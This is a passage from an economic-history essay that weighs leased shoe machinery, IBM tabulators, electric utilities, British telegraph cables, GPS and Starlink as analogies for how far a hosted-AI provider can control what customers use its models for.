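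There is less evidence that United used its leases to charge high prices overall. It earned about 10 percent a year on its capital after tax between 1925 and 1949, close to the average for 72 other makers of durable equipment. It earned much more on some types of machine than on others, and the court thought United set some prices to limit competition. United probably benefited more from being able to attach conditions to its leases than from not having to compete with its own past sales.

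### Where a patent holder's control ends

Patent law gives a maker another reason to lease. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Under the doctrine of patent exhaustion, the owner loses those rights over each item it sells.

For a few years the Supreme Court let patent holders get around this. In *Henry v. A.B. Dick* (1912), a company sold a mimeograph, a machine for copying documents, on condition that the buyer use it only with the company's own supplies. The Court ruled 4–3 for the company, which the law professor Dennis Crouch describes as a major turning point, partly because it prompted a campaign for reform. The Court overruled that decision in 1917, in *Motion Picture Co. v. Universal Film Co.* In that case, a company held a patent on part of a film projector, which another firm made and sold under licence. The patent holder tried to dictate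 which films buyers could show. The Court held that patent law gave it no such right, but left open whether a contract could impose the same limit.

A century later, the printer company Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to reuse them. Chief Justice Roberts explains in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017) that other companies can refill and reuse empty cartridges. Lexmark sued one of these companies for infringing its patents and lost. According to the summary in Justia's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* (2017), a patent holder that sells an item gives up all its patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions it tries to impose. It may still be able to enforce a contract against the buyer, but this protection is much weaker because a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and the company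 refilling the cartridges had no such agreement with Lexmark.

A genuine lease is different because the maker has not sold the machine. The U.S. Supreme Court made this distinction in 1918, when it upheld United's 17-year leases as a lawful use of its patents. The Lexmark decision kept a similar distinction for licences. SCOTUSblog reports that a patent holder can still use patent law to enforce limits in a licence, because a licence does not interfere with an owner's freedom to resell the way restrictions on a sale do.

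### How the courts cut back leasing

Since exhaustion did not apply to leases, the government turned to competition law. Section 3 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company to lease or sell goods on condition that the customer does not use a competitor's, if this may substantially lessen competition. It applies whether or not the goods are patented. In 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court used it to ban seven of United's clauses, including those on supplies, additional machines and royalties for work done on competitors' machines. United could no longer cancel one lease because a factory had broken the terms of another.

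The courts also struck down IBM's card condition. Federal judge Woolsey's decree (1935) gave the company six months to cancel the unlawful terms in its leases and notify its customers. IBM appealed, arguing that defective cards would cause errors that were hard to trace and damage its reputation. Justice Stone replied that IBM could instead require cards to meet a specification. Other companies could make suitable cards, and the government's own cards already worked in IBM's machines.

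In 1953 the District Court ruled that United had unlawfully monopolised the shoe-machinery market. It refused to split the company into three because United made all its machines in one plant, and it refused to ban leasing because many shoe factories could not afford to buy. Instead, it ordered United to offer every leased machine for sale on comparable terms, limit leases to five years, drop the full-capacity clause, charge separately for repairs and license its patents. United could also no longer refuse a customer without good cause, which took away much of its power to exclude.

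The same judge reviewed the results 14 years later in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation* (Wyzanski, 1967). He found that United's market share had fallen from about 85 percent to 62 percent by 1963. The number of machines it leased out had dropped from 91,000 to 26,000, and factories had bought more than 53,000 machines they had previously leased. The second-hand market was active enough for a new factory to start up without getting any machines from United.

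New technology also contributed to the decline. Older shoemaking methods, for which United offered more than 90 percent of the types of machine, fell from 55 percent of the relevant market in 1950 to a third in 1963, so United would probably have declined even without the decree. The growth of the second-hand market is easier to credit to the court, because factories could resell machines only once they owned them.

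Wyzanski thought the decree was working and refused the government's request to break United in two. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that a remedy had to end the monopoly and that ten years was long enough to wait for it to do so. United then agreed to a further judgment, *United States of America v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation* (1969), which required it to give up enough models to cut its share to 33 percent or less.

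IBM kept its market position longer than United Shoe did, even though it had lost the card condition, which was one way of profiting from that position. The government sued IBM again, and the case ended in a 1956 consent decree, *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation*, which dealt with the sale of tabulating machines, cards and parts. The decree required IBM to sell machines that it had previously only leased. By then IBM was moving into computers, which it went on to dominate. The government brought another monopoly case in 1969 and dropped it in 1982.

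### Conditions on purpose

Almost all of the disputed conditions protected sales, by determining whose cards went into a tabulator or whose machine worked on a shoe next. Conditions on what a machine could be used for were rare. One sentence in the 19 articles of United's standard lease limited a machine to the footwear-making operations it was designed for. This barely restricted the factory, since a machine for attaching heels is not much use for anything else. In the yardstick's terms, u was close to zero. Factories chose which shoes to make, in what style and for whom, and competed hard with each other. A tabulator had far more possible uses, but Stone's account of IBM's leases mentions no limit on what customers could count.

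Neither company had much reason to restrict what customers used its machines for. United charged for many machines by the pair of shoes, and IBM sold more cards when customers did more counting, so both earned more from heavier use, as Boulton and Watt had with their premium.

The law did little to stop them, either. The Clayton Act protects competitors from being shut out, and a lease can ban a use without shutting anyone out. Stone cites an earlier case in which the Supreme Court allowed an oil company to lease petrol pumps on condition that dealers use them only for its own petrol, because the dealers remained free to buy and sell other brands. The 1953 decree against United did not mention the footwear restriction. A lessor that wanted to limit the uses of its machines would probably have met less resistance in court than United and IBM did.

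The provider of a hosted AI model sells no copy of it, so patent exhaustion does not protect the customer. (Users do receive a copy of published weights, so the force of those licences is a separate question.) The provider can therefore attach conditions to the service that a manufacturer could not enforce through its patent after selling a machine. It can also enforce them more easily than a lessor could. United had to send someone to the factory to inspect or remove a machine, while a hosted model runs on servers where the provider can check and block requests. Unlike a machine for attaching heels, a general-purpose model has many uses that a provider might want to forbid and a customer might badly want.

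## Electricity: concentrated supply under a duty to serve

Unlike a lessor such as United Shoe Machinery, an electricity company can stop every machine in a factory at any moment without sending anyone there, because its customers buy a continuing service. But providing a continuing service does not always give the supplier control over use. Electric utilities did not decide what American factories made, partly because of how the technology worked and partly because of the law.

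### The meter and the factory's own power plant

A meter records how much electricity a customer uses, but not whether it powers a loom or a printing press. A utility that wanted to forbid a particular use would therefore have had trouble detecting it, whereas a telegraph company could read its customers' messages. The utility also could not block only that use, because the same current drives any kind of machine. It could only threaten to cut the customer off altogether.

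This mainly kept the details of what a customer did private, since anyone could learn what a factory made without a meter. Utilities could also consider purpose when they set prices. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter 499* (1907), an early law regulating utilities, allowed rates to vary with "the purpose for which used" as well as with the quantity and the time of day.

Large users were better protected by being able to generate their own electricity. Many already had a steam engine or water wheel that could drive a generator. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) traces the change from steam to electric power in American factories. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* gives the horsepower of motors that ran on purchased electricity and of those that ran on electricity the factory generated. The first column of figures below is Devine's, and the other two are derived from Atack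 and Bateman's data.

| Year | Motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Share of motor capacity run on the factory's own electricity | Bought electricity's share of all factory power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 63% | 2% |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 64% | 9% |
| 1919 | 53% | 43% | 32% |
| 1929 | 78% | 36% | 53% |

These figures measure horsepower, so they probably overstate the share of factories that could do without a utility. According to Devine, many small firms could not afford a power plant.

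A large plant with its own generators would have lost little by leaving the utility. Devine puts fuel or bought electricity at between 0.5 and 3 percent of total production costs. If a factory spent 2 percent of its costs on electricity from the utility, and generating its own cost twice as much, its total costs would rise by only 2 percent. But a factory without generators might have stood idle while it built a power plant.

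This protection weakened as steam turbines made large power stations cheaper. By 1929 nearly two-thirds of motor capacity ran on bought electricity. Large users still ran their own plants, however, and the motor capacity those plants powered had quadrupled since 1909.

### What the commissions required

Small customers depended more on the law. *Commission Regulation of Public Utilities* dates the Wisconsin and New York commissions' powers over utilities to 1907. By the 1920s about two-thirds of states had such a commission, according to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*.

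Wisconsin's law protected utilities from competition. If a town already had an electricity company with the new type of permit, no rival could set up there unless the commission found that the public needed one. In return, the company had to provide "reasonably adequate service" at reasonable prices. It could not charge one customer more than another for a similar service at the same time, or put any customer at an unreasonable disadvantage. If people could not get a service they could reasonably demand, the commission could order the company to provide it.

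If a utility's directors had refused power to a brewery because they disapproved of drink, the brewery would have had a good case for an order to reconnect it. But it could not have started the proceedings alone. The law required a complaint from a public body, a trade society or at least 25 people or firms, unless the commission investigated on its own initiative.

The duty was also weaker towards people no company had yet connected. In the 1930s, Washington State created public utility districts to bring electricity to areas that private companies refused to serve, according to the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *History of the Commission*.

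Regulation came before most factories depended on utilities. Two years after Wisconsin passed its law, purchased electricity made up only 9 percent of factory power capacity. It did not reach half until the late 1920s, when most states already had a regulatory commission. There is therefore little evidence from American history of how utilities would have treated dependent customers if the utilities had been free to refuse service.

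### Electric motors and the delay before productivity rose

Like United and IBM, utilities earned more when customers used more, so they would have had little reason to restrict what factories did even without a duty to serve. Edison's company promoted motors in the 1880s because factories would use its generators by day and lighting would use them at night. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free. Its engineers influenced factories' use of electricity through advice and favourable terms, which the factories could turn down.

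Factories took decades to work out how to use electric motors well. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long shafts that ran along the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first factories to install electric motors usually put one in place of the engine and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which was called unit drive. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room.

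Unit drive became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s, about four decades after Edison first sold electric power in 1882. Engineers had argued for years over whether it was worth the extra motors. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. Many small firms also had to wait for utilities to reach them.

Productivity growth also sped up late. Devine reports that output per hour worked in manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards. The index he uses implies growth of about 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half by 1929. Devine attributes much of the improvement to unit drive. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not separate the effect of motors from that of other changes in factories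 during the decade.

Most of these gains depended on decisions about layout and machinery that required knowledge of a particular trade, which power companies seldom had. A superintendent at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. Since the benefit was worth far more than the electricity bill, a factory had much to lose if the current stopped. Factories were buying more of their power from utilities as they rebuilt around unit drive, so they needed the duty to serve more in 1929 than in 1907.

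### Holding companies and the 1935 Act

State commissions regulated the companies that ran the power stations, but holding companies came to own enough shares in many of these companies to control them. The holding companies generated no electricity themselves, so state law usually did not treat them as utilities.

An investor could control a large business with little money by stacking holding companies. Suppose an operating company's shares are worth $80 million and half of them give control. A holding company buys that half for $40 million, which it raises by selling its own shares. A second holding company can then control the first for $20 million, and one investor can control the second, and through it the operating company, for $10 million, an eighth of what the operating company's shares are worth. EBSCO reports that some groups had as many as ten layers.

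In the early 1930s, three groups controlled about 47 percent of the country's electricity, according to EBSCO. The local market mattered more to a factory than the national one, because a factory could usually buy from only one utility, whoever owned it.

Samuel Insull, the president of Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, was the best-known of the holding-company owners. He had made his name by merging small utilities into one large, efficient system. His group later collapsed, and the Federal Trade Commission got some of its information about the group from auditors working for the receivers of his companies.

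The FTC investigated the industry from 1928 to 1935. The *Annual Report of the Federal Trade Commission* (1935) concludes that holding companies had so far done the public more harm than good. The FTC objected to their unsound financial structures and to the fees they charged the operating companies they controlled for services. In some instances, their profit on these services ranged from 50 percent to more than 300 percent of the cost. The state was left to regulate what the FTC called a "hollow corporate shell". State regulation failed mainly because holding companies owned the utilities, not because power crossed state lines. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Federal vs. State Regulation in 1930* (1930) cites an FTC estimate that only about 15 percent of power did so in 1929.

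These abuses cost investors and customers money, but they did not limit what anyone could use electricity for. The industry's political activity threatened the separation between supply and use more seriously. TIME reported that the National Electric Light Association, which Insull controlled, had spread propaganda in schools and colleges. According to the FTC, the hearings also revealed ties between utilities and newspapers, and the *New York Times* gave the revelations five front-page headlines in May 1931.

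If the law is what prevents a utility from choosing among its customers, the utility may be able to weaken that law by winning over voters and officials. Wisconsin's legislators tried to guard against this in 1907 by making it a crime for a utility to give free or privileged service to candidates, office-holders or political committees, with a penalty of up to five years in prison.

Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935. Rutledge (1935), a law school dean writing while the bill was before Congress, described it as a plan to dissolve nearly all interstate power holding companies by 1940, with an exception for "geographically and economically integrated systems" that could prove they were needed. The Act broke up the large groups and remained in force until February 2006. *PUHCA's Gone* (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006) points out that the agency that administered the Act had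 first recommended its repeal more than 25 years earlier. The duty to serve came from state law and did not depend on the Act.

Electricity therefore supports the separation argument only in part. Large factories could generate their own power, and utilities had little to gain from restricting them. But by the time most factory power came from utilities, commissions in most states could order a utility to serve a customer, and Congress soon limited how many utilities one owner could control. AI developers are under no general duty to serve, which weakens electricity as evidence that they will have little power over how AI is used.

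### Electricity and military power

Governments sometimes restricted what people used electricity for. During the First World War, the US War Industries Board limited civilian uses in important industrial centres to save power for war production. Ding and Dafoe cite this in *Engines of power* as evidence of how much military production depended on electricity. It also shows that a state could restrict uses across many utilities at once.

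Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at DeepMind, studied how general-purpose technologies change the military balance. They predicted that such a technology would help armed forces through many separate applications and higher industrial output. They expected these effects to take decades and to be greatest for forces that could draw on a strong civilian industry.

They tested these predictions on electricity from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War, using trade journals, officers' writings and the records of a British tribunal that heard appeals against conscription. They compared Britain with Russia, and electricity with the submarine, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses.

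Even leading armed forces were slow to adopt the technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its radio network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Electricity gave armed forces better searchlights, communications and control of their guns, rather than the electric death rays that commentators had predicted in the 1890s.

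Russia was willing to experiment with electrical technology, and its forces jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. But the country lacked the industry to use electricity widely. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans had access to detailed Russian orders, partly because the Russians lacked the skills to encrypt their messages. The Germans captured 100,000 men. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

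The gap in submarines was smaller. Russia had 18 before the war, and its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 sunk there by British submarines. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia's general poverty or conservative officers cannot explain its electrical weakness, because either would have held back its submarines too. The comparison is imperfect because the submarines themselves relied on diesel-electric engines from Germany. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that it is a single case.

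The US Army's experience helps explain why civilian industry mattered so much. Before the war, an army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also had to adapt its use of electricity to what private industry supplied. It had preferred direct current for its coastal forts, but it later adopted alternating current because civilian utilities had done so and a separate system was expensive.

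Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps. Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz argue that commercial ones spread quickly from leaders to laggards, although Horowitz notes that the cost of computing may limit the most advanced AI to the wealthiest countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a generator is much easier than using electricity throughout an army. They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, militaries could still be adopting it until around the 2050s. They also mention evidence that newer technologies have raised productivity sooner, so adoption may well finish earlier.

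### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Ding argues more broadly in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, and less by inventing it or dominating the industry that produces it. He says success depends on training many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to different trades. On this view, a country that trains the best AI models could still fall behind one that uses slightly weaker models everywhere.

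One objection is that a country can expand its use of electricity only if it can get the equipment. Russia bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments from abroad. When the war cut off these imports, Russian industry could not make replacements, even with support from the war industry committee. A country that makes such equipment may therefore be able to limit its use elsewhere by refusing to export it, even if utilities cannot restrict their own customers in the same way.

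Ding could answer that Russia could import electrical equipment for decades before 1914 and still lagged behind Britain, so lack of access cannot explain most of the gap. That answer is good for peacetime, when a country can buy what it cannot make, but much less convincing when the producers are rivals who may stop selling.

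## Submarine telegraph cables: British control of the world network

Among the older technologies, undersea telegraph cables are the strongest evidence against the claim that users stay in control when production is concentrated. A telegraph company handles every message its customers send, whereas an electricity company cannot tell what its customers do with the current. In the late nineteenth century, British companies owned most of the world's undersea cables. During the First World War, the British government read foreign telegrams, stopped some of them, and cut Germany off from its own cables.

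### How British firms built the network

Undersea cables needed insulation that kept out salt water. The best material available was gutta-percha, a tree sap from South-East Asia that softens when heated and can be moulded around a wire. The Gutta Percha Company of London began making cable in 1848 and soon had a near-monopoly. Laying cable also took a great deal of money, and according to King's Collections' *Submarine telegraphs*, Britain had a virtual monopoly of the capital, the technology and the raw material. In 1896 British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships.

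Britain also had the most customers. Its merchants, shipowners, news agencies and colonial officials wanted fast news from overseas. A lasting cable crossed the Atlantic in 1866, and by the early 1870s the network reached India, Australia, East Asia and South America. According to Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves*, British firms built, laid and operated almost all of the network.

British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's cables in 1892. The historian Daniel Headrick, in *Radio Versus Cable*, puts their share at 56.2 percent in 1908, compared with 19.5 percent for the United States and 9.4 percent for France. By 1923 the British share had fallen to 42.7 percent.

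These shares are an imperfect guide to control. Two American companies, Western Union and Commercial Cable, owned the busiest Atlantic cables, and in 1911 Western Union leased the last two that British firms owned. But many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies. Commercial Cable ran its lines from Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, to Nova Scotia in Canada, so a message could cross the Atlantic on an American cable and be on British territory at both ends. The largest British group, Eastern and Associated, also controlled the Danish company whose land lines ran across Russia to China, and the American company that operated the transpacific cable.

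### Cutting Germany's cables

In 1912 Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence decided that one of the first operations in a war should be to attack Germany's cables. According to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*, a coded telegram reached an officer at Dover just after midnight on 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war. By 3:15 his ship, the *Alert*, was dragging a hook along the seabed. Within hours it had cut five cables that linked Germany with France, Spain and the Azores, and through them with North America.

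This was the power to exclude, and it depended on ships and crews that could find a cable on the seabed, and on a navy to protect them while they worked. It did not depend on owning the cables, which belonged to the other side, or on where they came ashore. Britain's cable industry supplied the ships and the skills, so production helped, but a country that had bought a cable ship abroad could have done the same. Ashdown (2021), in *CS Alert*, uses the episode to think about offensive cyber operations, in which an attacker likewise disrupts a network it does not own.

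Britain and its allies also took over German lines for their own use. An encyclopaedia article from the early 1920s, reproduced by StudyLight, puts the length of German cable captured during the war at 20,000 nautical miles. From July 1917, one of Germany's lines to New York served as a link to Britain's Pacific cable. France got the other and brought it ashore at Brest.

### Reading the world's telegrams

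On 4 August 1914, before the *Alert* sailed, a censor arrived at the cable station at Porthcurno in Cornwall, where Atlantic cables came ashore. In the United Kingdom, 180 censors handled 50,000 messages a day, or about 280 each. Another 400 worked at 120 stations overseas, including those in Hong Kong, Malta and Singapore.

The censors observed traffic in order to restrict it, both to keep military information from reaching the enemy and to stop Germany from corresponding with its agents. Their power came mainly from the cables landing on British territory. Ownership made the work easier because in many colonies the censor could move into the office of the Eastern Telegraph Company.

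Countries without a large cable industry censored telegrams too. On 1 August 1914, neutral Denmark secretly ordered its telegraph staff to intercept "sensational and false messages" about Danish conditions, according to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history. Germany set up military censorship the same day and banned encryption in private telegrams. But Denmark could inspect only messages that entered, left or crossed the country, while Britain could inspect messages between foreigners on other continents because so many of the world's routes ran through its territory.

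### The Zimmermann telegram

After losing its cables, Germany gave encrypted diplomatic messages to the US embassy in Berlin, which sent them to Washington on American cables. Those cables passed through London, where British naval intelligence intercepted and decrypted the messages (Ehrman 2013, *The Zimmermann Telegram*). On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. In return, Mexico would recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona after a German victory.

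The cables were American, so this time Britain's power to observe came from its territory rather than from ownership. Britain could obtain the text, but it was in code, and Room 40, the Admiralty's code-breaking section, had to decipher it. Telegraph users could at least try to protect their messages with codes, whereas users of a hosted AI model generally can't hide a request from the provider by encrypting it, because the model has to process the unencrypted text to answer.

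Britain could not easily use what it had learned. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), by Foreign Office historians, explains that publishing the telegram could have made the Americans suspect that Britain was reading their messages too, and could have led Germany to change its codes. But the German embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram to Mexico in slightly different words. By handing over that version, Britain could make it look as though someone in Mexico had leaked it.

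President Woodrow Wilson received the telegram on 24 February, 39 days after Zimmermann sent it. Some Americans thought it was a fake until Zimmermann admitted writing it. The United States declared war on 6 April. The telegram caused a public outcry, but Germany's submarine campaign also contributed to the declaration, and the United States had already broken off relations over it on 3 February.

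### Weaponised interdependence

Britain's position in the cable network is an early example of a pattern that Farrell and Newman (2019) describe in modern finance and communications in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to develop hubs, points that are far better connected than the rest. Businesses create hubs because routing traffic through them is cheaper, and newcomers tend to connect where many others already have. States can later use the hubs for purposes the businesses never intended.

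Being the hub of a telegraph network gives a country a lot of power over other countries' messages. Suppose ten countries want to exchange telegrams. Linking every pair directly would take 45 cables, but connecting them all through one country would take only nine. That country could then watch or block messages on all 45 routes, instead of seeing only its own messages on nine. Any two countries that wanted to avoid it would have to pay for a new cable that served only the route between them.

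A state can exploit a hub in this way only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it use that authority. The United States and its European allies had both for SWIFT, a Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. Together they could obtain information about payments and cut a country's banks off from the network. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but Farrell and Newman found that it lacked the domestic institutions to require them to exclude other states.

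Britain met both conditions in 1914. The stations were on its territory, and it had a plan for war, hundreds of censors and a code-breaking section. It could use a cable without owning it. Similarly, a government can stop an AI company from supplying a model without owning the company, as happened in June 2026, when an order suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Farrell and Newman cite Britain's plans before 1914 to use its near-monopoly of communications to disrupt enemy economies.

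The cutting of the German cables fits the theory less well, because Britain had no legal authority over them and used force at sea, away from any hub. Cutting the cables pushed German messages onto routes through London, where Britain could observe more of them. The power to exclude can also conflict with the power to observe, because if Britain had shut Germany out of every cable, there would have been no Zimmermann telegram to intercept.

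### How long the alternatives took

Britain first used its power to inspect and ban foreign telegrams during the Boer War of 1899–1902. The historian Jorma Ahvenainen writes that censorship gave the British advance knowledge, and that the other great powers noticed. They tried to build or find alternatives, much as Clayton and colleagues would expect. American companies had already entered the cable business for commercial reasons.

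| Alternative | Begun | What it achieved | What Britain could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Atlantic cables | 1884 (Commercial Cable) | Took over the last British-owned Atlantic cables in 1911 | Inspect messages where the cables came ashore |
| French and German cables | Around 1900 | Some independent routes in peacetime | Cut them in war |
| Long-wave radio | 1906–1907 | 30% of North Atlantic traffic by 1923 | Listen in |
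| Shortwave radio | 1924 | Widespread commercial use from 1926 | Listen in |

The American companies took 27 years to displace British ones on the Atlantic. They were a good substitute for customers who disliked a British company's prices, but customers who feared British censorship gained little by switching, because the British government could impose the same limits on the American companies.

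France and Germany wanted cables that avoided Britain. Headrick calls this "a hopeless endeavor" because cables were very expensive and British ships could cut them in a war. In one night, the *Alert* undid much of what Germany had built over more than a decade.

Radio signals did not have to pass through a British station. The German company Telefunken began building a huge transmitter near Berlin in 1906, and Guglielmo Marconi opened a service across the Atlantic in 1907. A pair of transatlantic stations cost up to $4 million, compared with $7 million for a cable. France, which had few cables, invested heavily in radio after the First World War to avoid the British network. By 1923 the United States had long-distance stations with a total power of 3,400 kilowatts and France had 3,150, while the whole British Empire had 700. It had taken the other powers more than twenty years after the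 Boer War to end Britain's dominance.

Shortwave radio then made it cheap to communicate without British cables. A transmitter cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave station with the same reach, so a transatlantic pair would cost about $200,000. Small towns and remote outposts could now afford a transmitter. On some routes, Britain's own Post Office ruined the cable companies when its shortwave service took 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia within six months.

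Radio made it much harder for Britain to exclude other countries from international communication, but it also made them easier to observe, because anyone with a receiver could listen. When Germany turned to wireless after losing its cables, Room 40 had more messages to read. Britain understood that its own radio messages could be intercepted too, and kept its old cables open after 1928, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million a year. During the Second World War its cable messages to the United States and the empire stayed secret, while the Allies regularly broke German and Japanese radio codes.

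### Control outside war

Winseck and Pike (2008), in *Communication and empire*, argue that Headrick and others exaggerate how constantly the great powers fought over communications, and that much of the literature reads the conflict of the First World War back into earlier decades. In their account, the cable companies were multinational businesses that organised themselves into cartels, and governments often worked together to create a global system for trade and investment.

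They accept that states became more involved later. Construction of state-owned cables peaked between 1895 and 1910, and Britain resumed subsidies to private companies after officially opposing them for four decades. A lecturer at the US Naval College said in 1901 that countries had only begun to plan cables for military use in the previous ten years or so. Britain therefore probably did not build most of the network to control other countries. This is compatible with Farrell and Newman's theory, in which businesses create a hub for profit and a state exploits it afterwards.

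In peacetime, senders chose their own messages without direction from the companies or the British government, and the companies had a strong incentive to carry as many as they could. Price excluded far more people than politics did, since only about 3 percent of the world's population could afford to send a telegram around the globe.

The companies did have some influence over news. Official inquiries in five countries between the 1880s and 1910 found a good deal of truth in charges that cable firms, news agencies and newspapers had colluded to create monopolies. In Australia and New Zealand, competition between newspapers depended on access to the cables and on exclusive contracts with the news agency Reuters. This power to exclude was real, but private companies used it against commercial rivals.

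It is harder to tell how much the British government observed in peacetime. The historian Harold James, whom Farrell and Newman quote, writes that Britain's position at the centre of trade, finance and insurance gave its planners a unique view of where strategic goods went and how to interrupt their flow. They could have learned much of this from ordinary business without opening private telegrams.

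In peacetime, Britain had good reason to avoid censoring telegrams, because censorship would have angered customers and foreign governments and encouraged them to look for other routes. In 1914 those concerns mattered much less than winning the war. Countries at peace with Britain could also lose control over their telegrams, as France and Germany did during the Boer War, when their messages were subject to British censorship.

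## Satellite services in war: GPS and Starlink

Armies that once relied on undersea cables now rely on satellites, and a satellite service's operator can limit it remotely. The US government runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets a receiver work out its location. Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, which connects users to the internet. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and receive no signals from users, so the government does not know who is using them. A Starlink terminal exchanges signals with the satellites and needs an account, so SpaceX can single out individual terminals.

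### The deliberate error in GPS

A GPS receiver times signals from at least four satellites to work out its distance from each, then uses those distances to calculate its position. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) distinguishes two levels of service. Users with US authorisation can decrypt a protected code and get the Precise Positioning Service, while everyone else gets the standard one. Early tests showed that the standard service was much more accurate than its designers had expected. The military worried that enemies would use it, and in 1990 began to degrade it deliberately, a practice called selective availability.

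Selective Availability worked mainly by making the satellites' clocks slightly irregular. A clock error of about 133 billionths of a second makes a satellite seem 40 metres nearer or farther than it is, because the signal travels 40 metres in that time. Official figures in *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* put civilian accuracy at within 100 metres with the deliberate error and within 20 metres without it.

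Civilian users found a method, called differential GPS, that removes most of the error. A ground station that knows its exact position measures its distance to each satellite. If the true distance is 21,000,000 metres and the measurement is 21,000,040, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 40 metres, and nearby receivers subtract 40 metres from their measurements. This works because the clock error is almost the same for every receiver in the area. According to *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, local and regional corrections can make civilian GPS more accurate than the military service. The US Coast Guard ran a correction service that removed the error that another part of the government had added.

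An enemy with some technical skill could also have set up a ground station to correct the error. The error mostly inconvenienced people without access to corrections, who sometimes included American soldiers. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the military switched selective availability off because many of its own troops were carrying civilian receivers.

### Why the United States gave it up

*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) announced on 1 May that the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals would end at midnight, making them up to ten times more accurate. The error ended on all the satellites at once, and existing receivers needed no changes. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports a circular error of only 2.8 metres for a test receiver during the first few hours. That result came from one receiver on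 one night, so it is a less reliable guide to ordinary use than the official figure of 20 metres.

The government wanted businesses to adopt GPS more widely. It also had a more precise way to keep the signal from enemies. The official questions and answers in *Selective Availability* commit the military to "regional denial capabilities in lieu of global degradation". This means jamming the civilian signal in a war zone while American forces keep using their own encrypted signals, which are harder to jam. Regional denial still affects every civilian in the area, because the operator of a broadcast cannot choose who receives it.

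In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. The later version of *Selective Availability* says this would make the 2000 decision permanent and end an uncertainty that had worried civilian users. Leaving the feature out of the hardware made the commitment a very credible example of the self-restraint that Clayton and colleagues recommend. However, the commitment covers only the global error, and the United States kept the ability to jam signals.

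### BeiDou and Galileo

Other governments had already decided not to depend on American restraint. China began work on its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. A retired Chinese officer later blamed interference with GPS for the loss of missiles that China fired near Taiwan in 1996. Nobody has confirmed his account, and work on BeiDou was already under way, but the account illustrates the fear behind the project. BeiDou has served Asia and the Pacific since the end of 2012 and the whole world since 2020.

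The European Union approved the development of Galileo in 2002, partly because it did not want its transport and emergency services to depend on a foreign military. Galileo's first services began in December 2016. Common estimates put its cost at around €10 billion, about three times what the EU first expected to pay, and the cost of China's BeiDou at around $10 billion.

The EU needed 14 years to get a first service from Galileo, and China needed 26 years to complete BeiDou, though both are among the richest economies in the world. In peacetime, these systems are excellent substitutes for GPS, and an ordinary phone can combine signals from several systems. They are less useful in a war zone, because a state that jams GPS can jam them too. In 2004 the EU agreed with the United States to keep Galileo's public signals separate from the American military signal, which makes it easier to jam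 one without losing the other.

### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

SpaceX started sending Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Ukraine's army soon depended on them for communications, intelligence and drone control.

In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with unmanned boats that needed a Starlink connection. Walter Isaacson reported in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to disable. He said he had refused an urgent request to extend it to Sevastopol because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted this correction. SpaceX refused to extend coverage, and the better evidence indicates that it did not shut any off.

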